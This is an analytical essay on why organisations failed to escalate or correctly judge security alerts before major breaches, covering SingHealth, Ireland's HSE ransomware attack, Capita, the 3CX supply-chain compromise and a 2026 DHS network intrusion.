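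Suppose an employee thinks there is a probability p that a sign is part of a real attack. Let B be the blame she expects if she keeps quiet about a real attack, W the extra work and pressure if she reports a real one, and E the embarrassment and wasted effort if she reports a false one. If she considers only her own interests, she will escalate when

p × B > p × W + (1 − p) × E

If B is 90, W is 30 and E is 20, in arbitrary units, she escalates only if she thinks an attack is more than 25% likely. The organisation has much more to lose. If a missed attack harms it by 2,000 units and a false alarm by 20, it should want to hear about any suspected attack that is more than about 1% likely. Between 1% and 25%, the employee does best by staying silent, and the organisation and its patients bear the risk.

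The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds appears whenever the person who reports bears most of the harm from a false alarm and little of the harm from a missed attack, even if no one is lazy or malicious. This differs from the loss of trust caused by frequent false alarms, which experimenters have studied, because an employee may be fairly sure that a sign is real and still prefer not to be the one who reports it.

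The model also shows why better evidence may not help. As the employee becomes more certain, E matters less and disappears at p = 1, but W remains. If she expects no more blame for silence than extra work from reporting (B no greater than W), she will not escalate, however certain she is. Tan's message of 6 July is about W. He expected sleepless days and nights even if the report was correct, and perhaps especially then, so a colleague's assurance that the attack was real could not remove his objection. People do not weigh such costs this neatly, and most have some professional conscience, which the formula leaves out.

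RSIS's *SingHealth Cyber Attack* (2019), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, found a "culture of complacency" at SingHealth and IHiS. That fits the security officer who asked no questions, but it fits the administrators poorly, because they noticed the intruders, investigated the signs and eventually stopped the queries. The difference between the administrators and their managers suggests a narrower cause than culture, because a manager who reports an incident invites scrutiny of his whole team, while blocking a query is part of an administrator's ordinary job.

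### Whether an earlier report would have saved the records

The Committee concluded that the attacker was "stealthy but not silent" and that the theft was "not inevitable". It argued that IHiS could have stopped the attacker in time if staff had recognised the attack and acted. The opposing case is fairly strong, because an attacker blocked on one route might simply have switched to another. The intruders had customised malware, several hidden ways back into the network, and many stolen accounts. The Committee itself described them as a skilled and well-resourced group with the marks of an advanced persistent threat, meaning attackers, typically linked to a state, who run long campaigns against chosen targets.

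The events after 4 July support the Committee's view. The administrators knew little about the intruders' other footholds then, and the intruders were still active in the network on 19 July, but the measures around the database held. If a few administrators could protect the database within hours under those conditions, they could plausibly have done the same in mid-June. IHiS could have closed the connection between the hospital's Citrix servers and the database without much harm to patient care, because the connection was unnecessary. However, the intruders already had the Prime Minister's records by July, so they may have tried less hard than they would have in June.

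The last successful query was on 4 July, so Tan's delay between that day and 9 July did not expose any more patients' data. It did give the intruders longer in the network before the national agency could help, and nobody could have known on 6 July that the database was safe. The earlier failure to report, from 11 to 26 June, mattered most for the patients, and the inquiry's main explanations for it are poor training and a mistaken definition. The "no day, no night" message made most of the headlines, and it is easy to give it too much weight as a cause of the theft.

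IHiS had also been warned in early 2017, when testers simulated an attack and found weak administrator passwords and poor separation between parts of the network. An audit report went to IHiS's audit and risk committee two months after the test, and Liang told the inquiry that he had expected staff to fix the weaknesses immediately, according to The Online Citizen. The Committee found that IHiS mismanaged the repairs and that several of the weaknesses were still there when the attack came. IHiS also failed to check that they had been fixed. Fixing them would have made the attack harder, whether or not staff were willing to report it in June 2018.

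### New rules for reporting

Several of the Committee's 16 recommendations concern how warnings are reported and handled. It said IHiS should write an incident response plan stating when and how staff must report, with a wide range of examples and the signs of each. The plan must say clearly that staff have to report attempts to compromise a system, which directly contradicts Tan's definition. IT staff should train in realistic conditions to recognise the signs of an incident. IHiS should also appoint a competent incident response manager, rehearse its plans regularly, and decide in advance how people will communicate during an incident. The Committee also called for an advanced security operations centre.

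Iswaran told Parliament that attackers continually probe the government's networks for weaknesses, so making attempts reportable brings back the base-rate problem. The plan's examples and signs therefore matter as much as the new definition. A rule to report failed database logins from a server with other unauthorised activity would have caught the events of 11 June without requiring a report for every forgotten password.

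The government accepted all the recommendations and put the Cyber Security Agency in charge of following them up across 11 critical sectors. A new Cybersecurity Act, which came into force on 31 August 2018 during the inquiry, requires owners of critical systems to report incidents to the agency within set times. In MOH's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019), the health minister announced clearer reporting channels and escalation criteria, and monitoring of database activity. In HealthXchange's *SingHealth takes active steps to strengthen cybersecurity defence*, SingHealth promised regular exercises and described its staff as "empowered to identify and report" threats.

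These measures should help employees who are willing to report but don't know where, though they are less certain to help with those who know where and would rather not. The legal duty falls on the system's owner, who can meet it only if someone inside speaks up first. The announcements are not evidence that staff now report sooner. Establishing that would require records of later incidents.

The data protection authority fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000, its highest penalties up to then. IHiS dismissed Tan on 14 January 2019, demoted Wee, and fined seven managers, including Liang, according to The Edge Singapore. In the model, these penalties increase B, the blame an employee can expect for keeping quiet about a real attack. They don't reduce the workload that Tan dreaded, and they could make people more anxious about having their name attached to an incident. Liang's advice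 at the hearings came closer to addressing Tan's complaint. Liang said that staff should report even when they are unsure, and that their superiors should then give them breathing space to investigate.

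## Ireland's health service and Capita: reviews that time each warning against the attack

Two later attacks are documented in enough detail to compare each warning with what the intruders were doing at the time. In May 2021 criminals disabled most of the computers of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, six weeks after the HSE's antivirus software first detected their tools. In March 2023 intruders stole the records of 6,656,037 people from Capita, a British outsourcing company, after it had taken 58 hours to isolate a laptop flagged by a high-priority alert.

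### Six weeks of detections in Ireland

Most of what the public knows about the Irish attack comes from *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from PwC. The reviewers interviewed more than 190 people and analysed over 2,500 documents and other records, but relied on another firm's forensic examination of the machines. The public version replaces the hospitals' names with letters.

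The attackers got in on 18 March 2021, when an HSE employee opened a malicious Excel file sent by email. Eight weeks later they ran the Conti ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key.

| Date in 2021 | What the intruders did | Warning | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Took over one HSE workstation | None | Nothing |
| 31 March | Ran the attack tools Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on it | The HSE's antivirus detected both | Did not investigate |
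| 7 May | Broke into HSE servers for the first time | The antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on six servers | Did not notice until the HSE's security supplier wrote on 12 and 13 May |
| 10 May | Broke into Hospitals C and L | Hospital C's antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on two systems | Hospital C asked its own supplier, which said the risk was low |
| 12 May | Opened files in several hospitals | The HSE's supplier reported alerts on two servers, and Hospital A warned the HSE that evening | The HSE ran antivirus scans |
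| 13 May | Opened files on HSE systems | The supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May | The HSE's security team asked the server team to restart servers |
| 14 May, about 01:00 | Ran the ransomware | Hospitals reported failures from 02:50 | The HSE shut down all its IT systems |

HSE managers estimated that the ransomware encrypted 80% of their IT environment. Staff went back to pen and paper, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres. HHS, the US health department, describes the attack as the largest known on a health service's computers. The attackers posted a working decryption key on 20 May, but recovery took more than four months.

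### Alerts that named the intruders' tools

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for security testers who imitate attackers, and it lets them control a compromised machine remotely. Mimikatz extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. Ransomware groups commonly use both. The HSE's alerts were much more informative than Target's "malware.binary" because somebody has to operate these tools, and their presence suggests an intruder who wants passwords and control. An authorised security test can set off the same alert, but a phone call would usually establish whether one was under way.

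On 31 March the antivirus on the first workstation was running in a mode that recorded threats without blocking them. The investigators found no significant activity by the intruders from then until 7 May. PwC notes that ransomware attacks often involve one group gaining access and another carrying out the extortion, and the investigators saw signs of two groups here. The first group may have handed over to the second during those weeks, though this is a guess.

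At the end of March, the intruders' only known foothold was one workstation. Wiping it would probably have ended this attack, even if the technician had taken the malware for a stray infection. However, the group that sent the email had infected other HSE workstations since November 2020, so it may have had another way in. After 7 May, wiping the workstation would not have been enough, because the intruders were on several servers and had begun using accounts with extensive administrative rights.

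Nobody at the HSE noticed the detections of 7 May for five days. Understaffing is a good explanation. The HSE had no security operations centre, and nobody watched the antivirus alerts around the clock. It had the equivalent of about 15 full-time security staff for more than 70,000 devices. Two of the 15 were students, and most of the team had a background in general IT. One employee told the reviewers that "security is not in my job description but I do it part time".

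Understaffing explains less about 12 and 13 May, when people saw the warnings and responded. The supplier asked for full scans of two servers, and the HSE ran them the same day. When the supplier reported threats on at least 16 systems, the security team asked for restarts. A restart can clear a program from a computer's memory or let antivirus software finish removing a file, which makes it a sensible response to a fault or an ordinary infection. But on 23 March the intruders had set up the first workstation they compromised so that they would keep access after a restart. Restarting a server also destroys evidence in its memory.

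The HSE had a contract with an outside firm for help with critical incidents but did not use it. PwC attributed the weak response to a lack of security expertise and the absence of a procedure for such incidents. More people with the same training might have read the alerts on 7 May and restarted the servers six days sooner.

### Hospital A's warning

On the evening of 12 May, Hospital A told the HSE that intruders had compromised its network and that it suspected the activity was coming from the HSE. The next day, HSE staff found that the two internet addresses the hospital had asked about belonged to the HSE's own servers. But in an email sent at 12:47, about 12 hours before the ransomware ran, they concluded that the HSE was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way ...".

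The network's design makes the mistake easier to understand. The HSE and the hospitals shared a national network with few internal barriers, and many parts of it accepted each other's accounts. An intruder moving between the HSE and a hospital could plausibly look like an attack from either side.

The dates should have raised doubts, though, because the HSE's antivirus had detected Cobalt Strike on its servers on 7 May, before the first known compromise at Hospital A on 11 May. The HSE's staff did not connect the hospital's warning with the antivirus alerts, although the supplier reported both sets of alerts within a day of that warning. They could also have checked whether the two servers Hospital A asked about were among the 16 or more on the supplier's list.

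HSE staff had recognised by 13 May at the latest that an attacker was at work, but they did not treat it as an emergency. They mistakenly concluded that intruders at Hospital A were threatening the HSE across a shared network. Even so, the HSE had as much reason to call for help as if the attack had started on its own servers. It contacted neither an outside response firm nor Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

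### The organisations that investigated

Hospital A and Hospital C found the same intruders within a day of each other. The Cobalt Strike alerts worried Hospital C's staff, who asked their security supplier about them on 10 May. The supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus had dealt with the threat, but the antivirus had failed to quarantine the files. Hospital C did not investigate further, and it was among the organisations where the ransomware ran on 14 May.

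At Hospital A, the antivirus deleted the malware on several systems, but the staff still hired an incident response firm the next day. They reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed their firewall settings and used security tools they already had to contain the intruders. The ransomware did not run at Hospital A, although the investigators later found that the intruders had been able to reach some of its data.

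Ireland's Department of Health, which is separate from the HSE, had less warning than the HSE or Capita. On 13 May, its security supplier told it of a potential attack. The department contacted the National Cyber Security Centre and brought in a response firm, which installed detection and blocking software on most of its systems. The software stopped Conti from running on the vast majority of them, including critical servers.

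These comparisons are unusually close because the attackers and the week were the same, but they are not an experiment. Hospital A already had tools that the HSE lacked, and the HSE could hardly have installed new software on 70,000 devices in a day. The account of the department's response is also based on an interview with the National Cyber Security Centre, because the review did not cover the attack on the department.

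PwC concluded that a similar response by the HSE, particularly after the warnings of 12 and 13 May, would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. The HSE could have acted quickly by disconnecting the national network, as its technical staff decided to do on 14 May, about half an hour after declaring a critical incident. Doing so a day earlier would have disrupted hospitals across the country because of a suspicion, and would have been hard to defend if the suspicion had been wrong. Isolating the servers on the supplier's list would have caused much less disruption, but the intruders had compromised 180 systems across eight organisations, so it might only have delayed them.

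The ransomware also encrypted the server that collected the HSE's antivirus alerts. The HSE could not recover the server, so it could not determine which detections had reached the central console before the attack. The 31 March detection may never have appeared on anyone's screen, and it is unclear how many harmless alerts would have surrounded it.

### Capita's 58 hours

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), timed the Capita attack more precisely. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) draws its chronology from Microsoft's investigation and Capita's own incident report. Capita ran pension schemes and other services for companies and public bodies, and also sold the services of its security operations centre (SOC) to other organisations.

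| Time in 2023 | What the intruder did | Warning or response |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | Got in through a malicious file on an employee's laptop | |
| 22 March, 08:00 | | Detection software sent a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | | The SOC received a second alert, for missing its response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | Logged in with an administrator's account | |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Collected passwords from the laptop's browsers | Detection software identified the malware doing this |
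| 24 March, 18:07 | | The SOC quarantined the laptop |
| 28 March | Was still exploring the network | Capita took three other devices offline |
| 29 March, 09:22 | | Capita declared a major incident |
| 29 March, 17:26 | Began sending data out | |
| 31 March, 00:22 to 06:07 | Ran ransomware and reset 59,359 accounts' passwords | |

The intruder took about 975 gigabytes of data, including passport scans, bank details, health information and criminal record checks, though not all of these for every person.

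Capita aimed to respond to 95% of alerts at this level within an hour, so the SOC's deadline was 09:00. The administrator login came 3 hours and 21 minutes later, at 12:21 (the ICO gives 12:23 in one passage). The domain administrator's account gave the intruder control over many machines and accounts, whereas the laptop's owner had only an ordinary account. The ICO therefore found it more likely than not that a response within an hour, or even within four hours, would have confined the intruder to the laptop and prevented the theft. A response at four hours would have come only 21 minutes before the administrator login.

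This is a stronger counterfactual than the one for Target, because the intruder's next important step has a known time. It assumes that responding to the alert meant isolating the laptop. In June 2025, Capita told the ICO that the 58 hours had not passed without any response. It said its software had automatically stopped the malicious script at once. The SOC could not take the laptop off the network immediately, so it had raised a ticket for someone to do so.

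The ICO replied that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned the automatic stop and that the incident log did not clearly show it. In any case, the script had run long enough to download the programs QakBot and Cobalt Strike, which gave the intruder a foothold.

If Capita's account is right, the delay may have come while the ticket waited for someone who could disconnect the laptop. A SOC can meet a one-hour target by raising a ticket within the hour, but the intruder can keep working while the ticket waits in the next queue. A target for time to containment would have measured this more important delay.

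### A priority label that later evidence did not change

Capita's system graded alerts from P1, the most urgent, to P4, and it graded this one P2, or "high". The alert was in plain English and included the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", so an analyst who opened it would have seen that someone might be after passwords and stronger access rights. It also gave the laptop's network address and the number of the written procedure to follow. Target's analysts had to work out what an unfamiliar program was for, whereas Capita's had much of that work done for them and mainly needed to act on the alert.

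The label was based on what the software had detected by 08:00. Capita said it did not initially connect the script with QakBot, which began as a tool for stealing banking details and has since become a common way of delivering ransomware. On the afternoon of 23 March, Capita's detection software identified QakBot taking passwords from the laptop. Capita later said it had escalated the alert because of the password theft, but the quarantine came 29 hours after that detection.

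New evidence of this kind can greatly change the probability of an attack. In the worked example for Target, a second tool's alert raised it from about 1% to about 91%. The rise would probably have been smaller for Capita, because its two detections came from the same software. But if the alert's label doesn't change to reflect that rise, the alert stays among others that are much less likely to be real.

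The ICO found that the alert should have become a P1 once QakBot and Cobalt Strike were on the network, since both often precede ransomware. It thought correctly configured software would have upgraded the alert automatically, and treated the failure to upgrade it as a lack of effective threat assessment in the SOC.

How much a higher priority would have helped depends on when the software could have recognised the tools. If it could have recognised them within minutes of the download, a P1 might have prompted a response before the administrator login. By 13:06 on 23 March, the intruder had held the administrator's account for a day and quarantining the laptop would no longer have been enough, though the theft was still six days away.

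Capita had no other P1 alerts open at the time, so this one should have gone to the front of the queue. But Capita missed its response targets at every priority level throughout the six months before the attack, so even a P1 might have waited. Upgrading alerts too readily would fill the top category with false positives. A rule that raised the priority only when a second, different detection came from the same machine would have caught this case while adding a modest number of false positives.

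### One analyst per shift

Capita's SOC often had only one analyst on duty. The ICO considered three typical for a company of Capita's size, and cited studies suggesting that a SOC with about 200 alerts a day needs three to five per shift. Capita's own alert numbers are redacted in the public notice, but at ten minutes each, 200 alerts would take about 33 hours of work. With one analyst on duty around the clock, the SOC could get through 144 a day, even without breaks. The other 56 would carry over, and after a week the backlog would be nearly 400. Alerts not at the front of the queue would commonly wait days, however skilled the analyst.

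The reminder at about 08:50 did little to help because it went to the SOC, where the person who had to deal with it was probably the one who had fallen behind. A reminder to a manager, or to someone else with authority to disconnect the laptop, would have been more likely to get a response.

Capita's SOC had been slow to respond to alerts well before March 2023. In every month from November 2022 to March 2023, it responded to between 19% and 29% of P2 alerts within an hour, against a target of 95%. Capita told the ICO that the SOC had been dealing with many more alerts than usual, which was partly true. In the first three weeks of March, the daily number of P2 alerts was double the average for the previous six months, and the number of all alerts was 22% higher.

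The same figures suggest that a shortage of analysts may not have been the whole problem, because the SOC did worse in December and January than in March despite having far fewer alerts. The ICO acknowledged that poor training or inefficient processes might have contributed, and it criticised Capita for checking and updating incidents by hand. Its findings on the alert rest on documents and Capita's written answers, which show the delay to the minute but little about what the analyst on duty was doing or thinking.

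Capita's senior managers knew that the SOC was performing badly. In January 2023, two months before the attack, the company approved a proposal for more investment that had been made in September 2022. By March 2024 Capita had more than doubled its number of SOC analysts, which the ICO took as evidence that the company could have afforded to do so earlier.

### After the quarantine

When the SOC finally quarantined the laptop, the theft was still almost five days away. Capita told the user and the user's manager to scan the machine and change passwords. On 28 March it confirmed that the malicious file was gone and that a scan had found nothing, then let the laptop back onto the network. These steps dealt with the machine named in the alert, but the intruder had moved beyond it more than two days before the quarantine and was using the administrator's account to explore the rest of the network.

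The written procedure for the alert required analysts to find out how far the attack had spread. The ICO could not establish whether anyone had done this. According to Capita, the administrator account should never have been accessing anything from an employee's machine, so a search for its recent logins might have revealed the intruder. The 58-hour delay gave the intruder the chance to spread, but a wider investigation on 24 March could still have saved the data.

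By 29 March, the intruder was much harder to stop. Capita declared a major incident and called in forensic specialists that morning, but the intruder began taking data eight hours later. Once an intruder has several footholds and powerful accounts, an organisation may be unable to stop the attack even after recognising it.

The intruder could spread this far partly because Capita had not restricted where its administrators could log in. When an administrator logs in to an ordinary machine, a trace of the password can stay in its memory, and an intruder can use that trace to take over the account. The ICO thought this was probably what happened. Penetration testers, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses, had warned Capita about the problem in August 2022 and again in January and February 2023, each time for only part of the company. Capita fixed the weakness from the January report on 22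 March, the day the intruder got in, but had still not fixed the one from August.

Capita told the ICO that its "federated" structure made it impossible to analyse the test reports together, but its own rules required every report to go to a central security office. If Capita had properly restricted administrator accounts, the intruder might have needed much longer than four and a half hours to take one over, and the slow response would have done less harm.

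### Capita's objections and the settlement

Capita accepted that its security had been inadequate but objected to the ICO using its one-hour target against it. It argued that the target was internal and that neither the law nor any contract required it. Capita had set an ambitious target to encourage improvement, and it accused the ICO of exceeding its powers by commenting on it. The objection has some merit, because a regulator that holds companies to their own targets gives them a reason to set easier ones.

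The ICO answered that it had to consider how a company's security measures worked in practice. Besides Capita's own target, it looked at the published targets of 16 other SOC services for alerts of similar seriousness, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged 68 minutes. Capita took more than 14 times the longest of these targets to respond.

In April 2025 the ICO proposed penalties totalling £45 million, which Capita argued were disproportionate and legally flawed. On 10 October 2025 the two sides settled for £14 million, with the parent company to pay £8 million and its pensions business £6 million. The penalty was reduced because Capita settled, and it covered weak controls on administrator accounts as well as the slow response to alerts. Capita admitted the infringements and agreed not to appeal, so no tribunal will test the finding that a prompt response would have prevented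 the theft.

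## Warnings examined and judged false: 3CX in 2023 and Homeland Security in 2026

Capita responded late to a clear alert. In two other breaches, people examined the warnings and wrongly concluded they were false positives. In March 2023, customers of 3CX, a phone software company, and then 3CX itself dismissed warnings about a program in which attackers had hidden malware. In May 2026, analysts twice dismissed warnings about activity on the US Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) while intruders were inside it.

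An analyst may still get to an unread alert, and a larger team would probably get to it sooner. But once someone marks an alert as false, it leaves the queue and the organisation treats the activity as harmless. A faster team with the same evidence and reasoning would have met its response target but still reached the wrong conclusion.

Organisations also have trouble noticing these mistakes, because dismissing an alert is nearly always right. The illustrative company in the base-rate example has a detector that raises about 1,010 alerts a day, 10 of them real. If its analysts judge 95% of the real alerts and 95% of the false ones correctly, they rightly dismiss about 950 alerts a day and wrongly dismiss one every two days. About 99.95% of their dismissals are correct, so a manager who checked a hundred of them would probably find no errors.

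### A week on the 3CX forum

3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet, and in 2023 it had more than 600,000 customers. Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, used posts on the company's forum to reconstruct the week before the breach became public.

On Wednesday 22 March, a customer wrote that SentinelOne, a security product that monitors program behavior, had flagged an update to 3CX's desktop program. The alert listed shellcode, which is machine code of the kind attackers insert into running programs, and the injection of code into another program's memory. The customer downloaded the program again, got the same alert, and asked whether anyone was seeing the problem with other antivirus products.

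Other customers quickly reported the same warning. All of them used SentinelOne and had the same new version of 3CX, Update 7. They soon decided that SentinelOne had a glitch, and they created exceptions, which make the security software ignore a particular program. More customers reported the warning on Friday and on the following Monday and Tuesday.

On Tuesday 28 March, one user wrote that his organisation had applied the same "fixes" but that he did "not like defaulting to trust". He was worried about supply chain attacks, in which attackers tamper with a supplier's product to reach its customers. A few minutes later, a 3CX support representative joined the discussion for the first time and told customers to contact SentinelOne. When a customer suggested that 3CX should do this itself, the representative answered that there were hundreds if not thousands of antivirus products and it was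 "not exactly our place to comment". He guessed that SentinelOne might be blocking some function of Electron, the toolkit 3CX had used to build the program.

Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* argued that 3CX should obviously have spoken to SentinelOne. One reader doubted this was practical because the software company he once worked for had never managed to get an antivirus maker's attention. His point is fair about antivirus makers in general, but 3CX needed to reach only SentinelOne, and the growing number of customers they shared could have helped.

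Customers also couldn't easily tell whether the alert was false, because they didn't have the program's source code. SentinelOne could explain why its product had reacted, but it couldn't be sure what the program was meant to do, as 3CX's developers could. Sophos, a security company, made a similar point by comparing programmers working on their own code to drivers, who notice an odd noise sooner in their own car than in a rented one.

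### Why a clean VirusTotal result proved little

Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, later denied that the company had ignored the alerts. According to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), a summary of an article in The Register, he wrote in emails that the company had checked its program on the website VirusTotal. The site gave the program "the all clear", so 3CX considered the alert a false positive. He said false positives were not unusual for internet phone programs. The company checked again a few days later and got the same result.

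This account is hard to reconcile with the forum posts. The support representative's replies on 28 March, as Goodin quotes them, don't mention any check, although a clean result would have reassured worried customers. Perhaps the support staff did not know about it. TechTarget found it unclear whether 3CX's security team had investigated before 29 March, and the summary of Galea's emails gives no dates. Galea had an obvious interest in showing that 3CX had done something. Still, he was admitting to a misjudgment, and the mistake he described is easy to make.

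VirusTotal checks an uploaded file with dozens of antivirus scanners and lists the ones that flag it. The scanners are good at recognising malware that somebody has already found and analysed, but the attackers had made this version of the 3CX program themselves, so the scanners had little to recognise. They had also got into the system 3CX used to build its software, and 3CX then signed the tampered program as its own. A valid digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the company signed it, so it does not reveal tampering that happened before then.

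Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes SentinelOne's detections of 22 March as behavioural, meaning that they were based on what the program did when it ran. A clean scan of the file therefore did not contradict the alert.

Some invented figures show how little the scan should have reassured 3CX. Suppose the company had put the chance of a real attack at 10% before checking, and that VirusTotal clears 98% of harmless programs. If it missed only 2% of malicious ones, as it might with old and familiar malware, an all-clear would cut the chance of an attack to about 0.2%. If it missed 95%, as it might with malware made for one operation, the chance would hardly change:

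P(attack | all clear) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.097

The second check was a slightly better test, because the scanners' makers had had a few more days to learn about the file. But it was the same kind of test, and 3CX seems to have counted it as fresh confirmation. The other easy checks had gaps as well:

| Check | What a reassuring result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
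| Digital signature | Tampering after 3CX signed the program | Tampering before that |
| VirusTotal | Malware that the scanners recognise | New malware |
| Asking other SentinelOne users | A fault on one customer's machine | A SentinelOne error, or a tampered update |
| Watching network traffic for a few days | Malware that contacts its operators at once | Malware that waits |
| Comparing the program with a copy built on a clean machine | Most tampering during the build | Tampering with the source code |

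The most useful question was why this version behaved like attack code. The customers' reports all concerned Update 7, which suggested that the program had changed. If the cause was a harmless change, such as a new component that did something unusual, 3CX's developers should have been able to identify it. If they had found no feature that injected code into another program's memory, they would have had good reason to suspect tampering.

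ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* reported that 3CX later traced the problem to a ready-made library bundled with the program. The suspected file came from FFmpeg, a public project for handling audio and video. According to ReversingLabs, FFmpeg replied that it distributes only source code, that this code had not been compromised, and that the vendor was responsible for the finished file. 3CX could therefore have built a clean copy from the public code and compared it with the bundled file. This takes some skill, since two untampered builds often differ, but it would have directly tested whether the file had been tampered with.

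At least one team investigated why the program had set off an alert. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes how the security company's researchers took almost a day to find out why their own product had blocked a signed update from a trusted vendor. The account is marketing, and 3CX may not have had people with the same skills. But if specialists could find the reason in about a day, 3CX had time to get an answer from somebody before 29 March.

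### What changed the judgment

On Wednesday 29 March the security company CrowdStrike reported malicious activity coming from the signed 3CX program. The program was contacting servers the attackers controlled and installing further malware, and in a few cases a person was typing commands on the infected machines. CrowdStrike also matched the servers and an encryption key to an earlier campaign by a group aligned with North Korea. An error in SentinelOne's detection rules could explain an alert about injected code, but none of these findings. Galea said 3CX realised the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike gave it full details, and conceded that 3CX's response "by no means was Olympic medal standard".

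This evidence was probably not available a week earlier. Huntress, another security company, examined the malware and found that it waited seven days before contacting its operators. A copy installed on 22 March would have made its first contact on 29 March, so anyone watching the network before then would have seen nothing wrong. Huntress thought the delay might explain why some users had not yet noticed malicious activity. The clearer proof that 3CX and its customers were waiting for would not appear until the malware became active.

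The attackers had been preparing for months before the alerts of 22 March. ReversingLabs cites an analysis suggesting that they had access to 3CX's systems by November 2022, and Elastic found that the online file store used by the malware dated from December. The alerts therefore came too late to keep the attackers out of 3CX, but early enough to protect many of its customers.

### Exceptions that outlast the decision

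A customer who creates an exception applies today's judgment to future alerts. An exception for a single file, identified by its digital fingerprint, does not cover the supplier's next version. But an exception for a whole folder, or for everything a supplier has signed, carries over to later versions and may also cover whatever the program does next.

The activity CrowdStrike reported on 29 March came from the 3CX program itself, so SentinelOne may not have raised an alert on machines with a broad exception, just as the evidence became much stronger. Teams normally add such exceptions to suppress false alarms, but the 3CX customers used them to suppress a real warning. They also shared the exception on a public forum, where many other organisations could quickly copy it.

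It is unclear how many customers suffered because of an exception. In *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert*, Thick (2023) described what happened at ITS, an IT provider. SentinelOne first flagged the program on Sunday night and in many cases removed it, but the program still spread among the firm's clients for about 40 hours from late Tuesday afternoon. The notice gives no reason. An exception could explain the spread, but so could machines that did not run SentinelOne.

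Customers were under pressure to create exceptions because the security software was removing a program their staff used to make calls. Palo Alto Networks recalls angry customers and call centres that could not work. Going back to the previous version would probably have restored the phones at less risk, since the forum reports were all about Update 7. An exception that expired after a day or two would have forced someone to look again.

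### Two dismissals at Homeland Security

HSIN is an unclassified platform that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to share information with other federal agencies, state and local authorities, and foreign and private partners. DHS and its partners plan security for large events on it and exchange reports on threats and persons of interest. In the summer of 2026 it was supporting the football World Cup. It has more than 55,000 registered users, according to *DHS Confirms HSIN Breach*, a post on the security blog The CyberSec Guru (2026).

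The department detected the hackers' activity in May and dismissed it, but this was not public until 13 July, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported it in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*. The news site Nextgov had reported the intrusion on 30 June. A week later, TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* (2026) incorrectly stated that the hackers had been there "undetected for weeks", a natural conclusion from what the public then knew.

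TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026) describes the internal DHS summary behind that story in more detail. Automated systems and analysts flagged suspicious activity from 15 May. Analysts twice ruled it a false positive, and the department declared a breach on 4 June, 20 days after the first flag. At some point the intruders altered files on the servers, ran malicious code through a legitimate web-server program, installed backdoors (hidden ways to get back in), stole files containing login details and deleted logs.

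Nobody has said publicly which of these actions set off the alerts, so it is hard to judge how reasonable the dismissals were. Administrators also change server files, run unfamiliar code and delete old logs, so an analyst who saw only a web-server program behaving oddly could reasonably have suspected maintenance, much as 3CX's customers trusted a signed program. Altered files, a new backdoor and missing logs on the same server would have been very hard to explain as maintenance. A call to the server's administrators might have settled the question, but the public accounts do not establish whether anyone made one.

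The second dismissal is more troubling than the first because there had been two warnings by then. How much the second review helped as a check depends on how independent it was. If two reviewers each wrongly dismiss 20% of real attacks and work independently, they will both dismiss the same attack only 4% of the time. If the second reviewer simply accepts the first one's explanation, that rate stays close to 20%. The second reviewer also may not have seen the earlier alert, because it had already been dismissed. The published details do not include who made either decision or what changed the department's mind in early June.

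By July, investigators had not identified the intruders or determined whether they had copied any documents, partly because the logs had been deleted. If the intruders deleted them after 15 May, a correct judgment on the first alert might have protected both the logs and the system.

Treating every such alert as an attack can also waste money and disrupt work. Security Magazine's *False Alarm on Commerce Dept Cyber Attack Costs Almost $3 Million* (2013) describes a job-development bureau of the US Commerce Department that believed a virus threatened its whole network. Officials spent nearly $3 million destroying computers, hiring consultants and setting up temporary networks, and 200 employees went for months without email or access to internet servers. There had been no such attack. Like 3CX, the bureau accepted an explanation without testing it well enough. At HSIN, analysts could have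 kept the alert open and copied the server's logs without shutting anything down, so little would have been lost if the alert had been false.

### The department's reply and the staff cuts

In early July, DHS confirmed a "recent cyber incident" but did not name the affected network, which it called a "specific, unclassified legacy information sharing environment" (Satter, 2026, *US Department of Homeland Security says it is probing a cyber breach*). The department said it had isolated the affected systems, mitigated the vulnerability and begun a forensic examination, and that there was no indication the intruders had reached classified networks. It did not say when it first detected the intrusion.

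Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected that the information in HSIN was "highly sensitive" even though it was not classified, and that its exposure "risks national security". Both descriptions can be true, because the department was addressing whether the information was classified, while Warner was concerned with what an intruder could learn about police operations or plans for protecting a stadium. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 7 July, in *House committee wants details on DHS network hack*, that the House Homeland Security Committee had also asked for a briefing.

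Early official statements about a breach deserve some caution. After an intrusion at the federal emergency agency FEMA in 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that "no sensitive data was extracted from any DHS networks". A CNN report carried by KTVZ described an internal document that contradicted her. The document dates the officials' confirmation to 10 September, 12 days after her statement, so she may not have known. The HSIN readout is also an internal document, and DHS had less reason to make it flattering. But the public knows it only through journalists' summaries, and a short summary can easily leave out the reasons an analyst gave at the time.

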